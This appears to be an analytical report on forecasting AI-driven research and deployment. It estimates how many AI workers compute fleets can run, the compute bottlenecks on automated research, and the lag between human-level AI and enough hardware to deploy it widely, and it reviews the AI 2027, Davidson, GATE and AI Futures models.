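So few people work in AI research that a fleet of chips able to replace only a tiny part of the world's workforce could still greatly enlarge the AI research workforce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the staff of the leading developers at about 10,000, not all of them researchers. Its median estimate is 7 million digital workers on tasks AI could already do, which is less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers but 700 times that staff. The low end of its range, 400,000, is still 40 times that staff.

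At the median, matching the labor of 10,000 people would take about 700 of the 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used to run models in October 2025. If research took 100 times as many tokens as ordinary work, matching 10,000 researchers would take about 70,000 H100e, or 6% of the company's whole fleet at the time.

Developers have begun to use their chips to run AI systems that work on AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading developer's effective workforce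 would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its summary says that by the end of that year, one company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. The calculation for the last quarter of 2027 has five steps:

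1. The world has 100 million H100e, and the leading company uses about 15 million of them.
2. The company assigns 6% of its compute, rounded up to 1 million H100e, to running AI researchers.
3. It runs them on 10,000 chips of its own design, each with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times the memory speed.
4. Better algorithms have shrunk its best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion.
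5. The chips run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each, or about 260 million tokens per second in total.

The headline figure of a million copies at 500 words per second would be about 670 million tokens per second, 2.6 times this result. With k at 40 tokens per second, the lower figure equals 6.5 million worker-equivalents. If research needs 100 times as many tokens, that falls to 65,000, still several times the current staff of the leading developers.

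Dean's assumptions about 2026 have held up fairly well.

| | Forecast for 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock at the end of the year | 40 million H100e | About 56 million (projected) |
| Leading company's average use | 4 million H100e | About 3.8 million at OpenAI, if its fleet grew fourfold |
| Leading company's compute spending | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
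| Share for serving customers | 28% | Less than a third at Anthropic in the first half |
| Share for running AI researchers | 4% | About 8% at Anthropic in one week of July |

The last figure assumes that research took two thirds of Anthropic's compute. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass 15 million H100e around July 2027, so the forecast may underestimate the number of chips.

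The efficiency assumption is much less secure. Dean's model becomes five times smaller between the second and fourth quarters of 2027 while becoming far more capable. Software gains for a fixed level of ability have been around 3.5-fold a year. Dean expects a faster gain because he expects AI to have sped up AI research 50-fold or more by then. Without the smaller model, the same chips would produce roughly a fifth as many tokens. The size of the AI research workforce therefore depends partly on the success of the research it is supposed to explain.

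Dean also assumes sessions of 20,000 tokens. The same memory would hold fewer than a quarter as many copies at 88,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' median for coding requests.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. In Dean's forecast, the leading company in late 2027 uses 35% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run its AI researchers. Dean keeps the researchers' share at that level because running more of them would leave too little compute for experiments.

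How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies that want the same research at the lowest cost raise their ratio of compute to labor by σ%. In a common model, with L for labor, C for experiment compute and equal weight on each, research effort is:

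**Effort = (½L^r + ½C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The table shows what happens to research effort when labor grows but experiment compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates span almost the whole range in the table.

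The estimates conflict because they define the scarce input differently. The higher estimate counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by using far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace labor. The lower estimate counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

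Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is based on better data, but it changed when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, which should have had no effect.

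Past growth in compute is some evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. Over the past decade or so, companies' compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than their research staff. If the two were useful only in fixed proportions, most of that compute would now be worthless, yet developers still want more. This argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, though this saving disappears if researchers have to test on ever larger models.

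A shortage of tasks that AI can do could limit progress even if compute for experiments is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much work AI can do per unit of compute from the share of research tasks it can do at all, and assumes that this share never reaches 100%. As with software releases, the work left to people then limits the overall speedup. If that work is a tenth of the total, the limit is tenfold.

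### How many researchers can work at once

Additional researchers are useful only if they can do useful work that others aren't already doing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of automated research leave out this limit. A second team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds little, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles the output. In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of the available effort and the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine.

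Many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Suppose a researcher spends four days interpreting the last experiment and designing the next one, which then runs for three days. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the four days to about two hours but makes the whole cycle only 2.3 times as fast. More chips would allow more experiments in each cycle, but each experiment would still take three days unless its work could be divided among them.

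AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with identical knowledge, share complete records of their experiments and join a project without onboarding. Trammell expects easier coordination to produce a large one-time gain, followed by a new limit. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

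The outcome depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, research accelerates as the standard models predict. If it falls somewhat behind, research still accelerates, but the acceleration takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

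### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers could partly get around both limits by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

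Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions as the models, with at least two experts on each task. They compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

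In the seven-day example, cutting the three days of running time by a factor of 2.3 as well would shorten the cycle to about 1.4 days, five times as fast as the original. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models' speed at matching the experts' results is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

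The result is good evidence that better judgment can replace some experiment compute, but weaker evidence about adding more researchers of the same quality. In the closest test of that, Opus 5.0 thought much longer between experiments. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, but the interval around the efficiency estimate includes no gain. The benchmark also doesn't test whether thousands of agents can divide up a project.

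Real research is messier than these tasks, which came with a fast and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. None of the 540 submissions they examined had a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may not be a weakness specific to AI.

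### When research repays the wider economy

Research takes chips away from customers now, but if it lets every chip do more work, customers may get more AI labor later. Suppose a developer moves a share x of its serving chips to research for one year and then moves them back. The labor gained in the following year exceeds the labor lost if:

**(G^s − 1) × R > x**

G is still the yearly software gain, and s is the fraction by which the extra research speeds it up. Without the change, customers would have received R times as much AI labor in the second year as in the first.

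If G is 3.5 and the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, R is about 8.8. If the developer moves a fifth of its serving chips to research, software progress has to be only about 2% faster to make up for the lost labor. That seems easy to achieve, because a developer that had split its compute evenly between serving and research would have 20% more for research.

The condition is harder to meet if AI labor gets cheaper as it becomes plentiful. If its price falls as fast as its supply grows, the second year's labor is worth no more in total than the first year's, and R is 1 when measured in dollars. Progress then has to be about 15% faster. Twenty percent more compute might achieve that if progress rises nearly in proportion to research compute, but not if experiments that must run in sequence limit progress. A longer payback period would make the condition easier to meet.

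Customers benefit only if the research improves the work they pay for. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other jobs. A developer might also use every gain to run a larger model or do more research, which would postpone the benefit. If the developer serves fewer customers, it may also have less revenue to buy chips.

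The benefit would be much larger if each improvement in AI sped up the next one without additional chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability, increased research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%. In a note from METR (2026), two of them add that the evidence for the various possible bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

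Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that gains in choosing experiments could push the total past the threshold if their trend also holds for leading developers and AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the threshold is much harder to reach, and it cannot be reached once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

A developer can give priority to research and still increase its capacity to serve customers. In Dean's forecast, the share of the leading company's fleet used for serving falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in late 2027, but serving capacity rises from about 1.1 million H100e to 2 million because the whole fleet grows. If the share had stayed at 28%, serving capacity would have reached 4.2 million H100e.

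## Adding hardware buildout to a timeline model

To forecast when AI could do a given amount of work, forecasters can start with a date for the first human-level AI and then estimate when enough chips will be running to do that work. The work can't happen before the later of these two dates. The sooner human-level AI arrives, the more likely it is that there won't be enough chips until later.

### The later of two dates

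Let T be the capability date, when the system first exists. Let N be the number of worker-equivalents in the forecast, and let T_hw be the date when the chips serving users could support N of them. Wide deployment then comes no earlier than:

**max(T, T_hw)**

The buildout lag is T_hw − T, or zero if the chips are ready first. Deployment can come later than both dates, because employers also need time to hand over the work.

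Suppose the chips running at the end of 2026 could support 50 million human-level workers, a more cautious figure than the 88 million in the earlier example. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projected for a fixed model, it reaches 1 billion workers, roughly the size of the world's knowledge workforce, in mid-2029.

| Human-level AI arrives | Capacity at that date | Lag | A billion workers no earlier than |
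|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50 million | 2.4 years | Mid-2029 |
| End of 2027 | 170 million | 1.4 years | Mid-2029 |
| End of 2028 | 580 million | 0.4 years | Mid-2029 |
| End of 2030 | 6.7 billion | None | End of 2030 |

If T is before mid-2029, moving it earlier lengthens the lag but doesn't change the deployment date. Hardware therefore matters most to people who expect human-level AI soon. Someone who expects it in 2035 can mostly ignore the buildout, unless chip growth slows sharply or the system needs far more computing per job than the example assumes.

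Changes in T can matter less than they seem to. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. If the date for human-level AI moved by the same amount, the date for a billion workers in the example would move only from late 2029 to mid-2029.

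An earlier T still matters for work that takes less hardware. AI research, for example, needs far fewer than fifty million AI workers, a number equal to more than a third of US full-time employment.

N also has to match the milestone. An Automated Coder could take over the work of at most the world's 30 million or so software engineers, and the chips in the example could already support that many. Combining the Automated Coder's arrival date with a target of a billion workers would assume that a programming system could do every office job.

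### How long the lag lasts

If W is capacity on the capability date and capacity grows g-fold a year, then:

**Lag = ln(N ÷ W) ÷ ln(g)**

At 3.4-fold growth per year, the 20-fold increase from 50 million workers to 1 billion takes ln(20) ÷ ln(3.4) = 2.4 years. The table gives the lag for other growth rates. Its last column assumes that each job takes 100 times as much inference, as Ord thinks it might at first, so the same chips can run only 500,000 workers at the start.

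| Yearly growth in capacity | From 50 million to 1 billion | From 500,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (investment stalls) | 7.4 years | 18.7 years |
| 3.4× (hardware only) | 2.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 8.8× (2.5× from chips, 3.5× from software) | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 10.2× (3.4× from hardware, 3× from software) | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |

An error in k shifts T_hw less when capacity grows faster. A tenfold error moves T_hw by about one year if capacity grows 10.2-fold annually, by 1.9 years at 3.4-fold, and by 5.7 years at 1.5-fold.

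Forecasters should also convert the answer back into chips and electricity, because the formula doesn't limit the growth rate. If the 20-fold increase came entirely from adding H100e, the 44 million running at the end of 2026 would have to grow to 880 million by mid-2029. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, they would need about 360 GW of IT power, nearly nine times as much as in 2026, which seems out of reach.

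With the 8.8-fold growth rate, about 156 million H100e and 90 GW would be enough by the spring of 2028. 90 GW is still more than double the power used at the end of 2026, but the chip stock would only have to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. A lag of a year or two therefore depends at least as much on better software as on construction.

### Working with two uncertain dates

Forecasts of T are too uncertain to reduce to one year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows at an accelerating rate. Hardware could easily add a delay if human-level AI came in 2028, but almost certainly wouldn't if it came in 2049.

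Capacity is uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for the number of workers OpenAI's chips could support runs from 400,000 to 300 million, a 750-fold range. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, that uncertainty alone spreads T_hw over 5.4 years.

Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2035, and enough chips to run N AI workers are equally likely to come online in 2027, 2030 or 2033. Both dates have a median of 2030, but the median deployment date depends on how they are related.

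| Relationship between the dates | Median deployment date | Chance of deployment by 2030 | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early T goes with an early T_hw | 2030 | 67% | None |
| The dates are unrelated | 2033 | 44% | 1.1 years |
| An early T goes with a late T_hw | 2033 | 33% | 1.7 years |

If the dates are unrelated, there are nine equally likely pairs. Deployment by 2030 requires both dates to be 2030 or earlier, which happens in only four of the nine, so the median deployment date is 2033. Taking the later of the two medians would wrongly give 2030.

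Several causes move both dates in the same direction. More chips help developers train the system sooner and run more copies of it. If human-level AI needs only a small model, it will take less compute to train and to run. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects compute and investment to keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons this trend might change. Either could delay both dates.

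Long reasoning has the opposite effect. It can bring T forward, but each worker then takes more hardware, so T_hw is later.

The simplest way to include these relationships is to simulate the causes. The forecaster draws a rate of chip growth, a rate of software progress and an amount of reasoning per job, then uses the same three values to calculate both dates. The later date is one possible deployment date. After thousands of draws, the forecaster can report the median and range of these deployment dates.

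AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how fast AI research would accelerate after full automation if only AI's judgment about which experiments to run were improving. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of research speed takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027.

If that is right, short timelines go with fast software progress, which would shorten the lag just when hardware is scarcest. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the relationship holds, because so much compute would have accumulated by a later date that progress could be extremely fast then too. Both could be true, since an early T might come with a higher g and a late T with a higher W.

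### When the trends change

Investment could jump once buyers see that the system works, but most of the money wouldn't produce chips until new factories opened, and those take two to three years to build. Suppose capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for two and a half years and 6-fold a year after that. Growing from 500,000 workers to 1 billion then takes 5 years instead of 6.2, but growing from 50 million to 1 billion still takes 2.4 years, because capacity reaches that level just before the new factories open.

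A developer can add some capacity sooner by renting chips and using fewer of its own for research. If that multiplies starting capacity by J, the lag shrinks by ln(J) ÷ ln(g). In the earlier example, OpenAI could have served 5.9 times as many workers by renting a quarter of other users' chips and using 90% of its own for customers. At 3.4-fold growth, this would shorten the lag by about a year and a half. But if W already includes the whole world's chips, renting them to a different developer adds no capacity.

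AI could also speed up the buildout by designing better chips. Better designs improve only new chips, while better software also improves the chips already running. Suppose the world's capacity would have grown from 1 unit to 3.4 in a year. If the new chips are twice as fast as planned, capacity reaches 5.8 instead. If software doubles the output of every chip, capacity reaches 6.8. AI might help build factories and power plants faster too, though construction would still have to wait for transformers and turbines.

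The trend in software efficiency may depend on T. The examples so far have assumed that the computing needed for human-level work decreases on a fixed schedule, even before any system can do the work. But developers may not be able to reduce the computing a system needs until they have built it. In that case, the first system needs the same amount of computing whenever it arrives, and the software gains start at T.

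| Human-level AI arrives | A billion workers, if software gains follow the calendar | A billion workers, if software gains start at T |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| End of 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |

This table uses growth of 3.4-fold from hardware and 3-fold from software. If the software gains start at T, getting the system a year earlier brings deployment forward by about half a year. Epoch AI's price data give some support to this assumption, since costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. The claim that an earlier T leaves deployment unchanged is therefore probably too strong, though limited hardware still cancels much of the benefit.

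### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model comes close to the two-date method because it requires enough computing power to run the AI workers as well as to train them. It starts from a training-compute threshold based on biological anchors. According to the AI Futures Project, the model then divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them.

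As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, and the resulting better software and chips let AI take over still more. The hardware trend isn't fixed, because progress in AI feeds back into chip design.

With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than those settings assumed, and updating the settings gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model is a weaker guide to progress after AI research is fully automated, which Davidson doesn't claim it describes well.

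### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy in which AI gradually automates work and part of the extra output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how to divide computing between training and running "digital workers" so as to maximize people's consumption far into the future.

More training lets AI do more kinds of work. With the default settings in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), AI can do 10% of tasks until training reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ effective operations. The share then rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training, reaching 55% at about 10³³·⁵ operations and 100% at about 10³⁶·⁵.

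The hardest tasks need about 10²⁴ operations per digital worker per year, or 3 × 10¹⁶ per second. *GATE* assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one worker needs about 32 chips. The 44 million H100e running at the end of 2026 could support only about 1.4 million such workers, before any gains from software. A forecaster who uses this requirement will get a much longer lag than one who uses token counts from today's models.

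*GATE* also connects T to the compute needed to run the system. If developers have done only a tenth of the training a task needs, they can make up for it by using 100 times as much inference. They reach the capability early, but the same chips support a hundredth as many workers. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, that adds 3.8 years to the lag.

The extra inference compute is no longer needed once someone trains a large enough model, which takes about a year if effective training compute keeps growing about 10.7-fold a year. This suggests a shortage caused by long reasoning would last longer than the three months Greenblatt expects, but much less than the six years in the table of lags.

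Building chips quickly is expensive in the model. If companies add chips at a yearly rate of x times the existing stock, then with the default settings each unit of computing costs more than it would in a slow expansion, by a factor of:

**((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x**

Growing the stock 1.5-fold a year requires an x of about 0.41 and triples the cost. Growing it 3.4-fold requires an x of 1.22 and raises the cost 14-fold. The model also assumes that 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year, so owners have to add more chips to sustain those growth rates.

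These costs look too high for recent years. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. By this formula, that should have raised costs about 12-fold, but chips kept getting cheaper for the same performance. Suppliers could still move factory capacity from phones and other products. As they use up that capacity, the formula may become more realistic.

The planner's foresight has the opposite effect on the lag, because the planner anticipates the value of automation and builds chips long before they pay for themselves. Epoch AI found that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP. Even with pessimistic assumptions about research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Simulated economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicts AGI in 2034 with its median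 settings.

Real investors have been far more cautious. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, while actual AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. When they gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also reduced its expected return on research, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment.

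Potlogea and Ho also consider the model's prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They treat the results as a guide to what drives growth rather than to when it will happen. The main lesson about the buildout lag is that early investment can eliminate the wait for chips, but only if investors are confident in the system before it exists.

*GATE* doesn't model electricity supply or chip factories separately. Its only physical limit on computing comes from the heat the Earth can release. At the speed the model assumes for an H100, that limit is about 140 million times the capacity of the chips running at the end of 2026. The model also leaves out the time employers take to adopt AI, the robots needed for physical work, and competition between companies. Potlogea and Ho use "full automation" to mean that AI can do every task, not that it is doing them all.

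### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model gives a more detailed estimate of T but doesn't count the workers available to customers. It models the leading developer's progress from an Automated Coder to an AI that can do all AI research, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

The latest update from the AI Futures Project uses three methods to date the Automated Coder. They extrapolate the length of the coding tasks AI can do, developers' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters give most weight to the last of these. A simple version assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at regular intervals:

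**Months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20, which give 21 months.Reducing the present speedup to 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest possible value, gives 44 months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can change T by about two years, nearly as much as the hardware lag in the first example.

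Hardware also affects T in this model. Training and experiments both use compute, and the AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow as developers run into limits on chips, money and energy. This slowdown, together with slower growth in research staff, made the group's date for superhuman coding about a year later than in its previous model. The latest version also simulates the leading developer's training run, because new algorithms don't improve a model until the developer trains one with them. This delay makes very fast progress less likely.

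The main omission on the hardware side is that AI may speed up chip design and production. One forecaster tries to allow for this by limiting the time from an Automated Coder to expert-level AI, with the limit for each simulation chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Another forecaster, in the AI Futures Project's original forecasts, raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, partly for the same reason. These adjustments are guesses, but leaving them out would mean assuming that AI able to do nearly all research has no effect on hardware.

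The model's compute data date from December 2025, and the forecaster who sets the time limits now expects more investment than he did then. All the forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so combining them with a chip forecast that allows for strict regulation would be inconsistent.

Adding the full buildout lag to the revenue method's forecast would count the hardware limit twice. The AI Futures Project earlier calculated that if frontier AI revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Developers earn most of that money by running models for customers, so the trend already reflects how many chips they have, and extrapolating it is closer to forecasting deployment than capability.

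### Errors to check for

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Adding today's lag to a future capability date | The lag is the same for every T. With T at the end of 2029, adding 2.4 years gives 2032, although in the example the chips are ready in mid-2029. |
| Taking W from today's models | Starting capacity stays the same when the forecaster assumes that the new system reasons for longer. |
| Using growth in effective training compute as g | The growth rate is around 10-fold before the forecaster adds any software gains for inference. |
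| Starting with one developer's chips and extending its growth indefinitely | The developer eventually has more chips than the world does. |
| Assuming that new investment adds chips at once | Growth accelerates in the same year as T, with no wait for factories or power. |
| Treating T and T_hw as unrelated | Changing the forecast for chip growth moves T_hw but not T. |
| Reporting max(T, T_hw) as the expected date | The forecast has employers handing over all the work on the day the chips are ready. |
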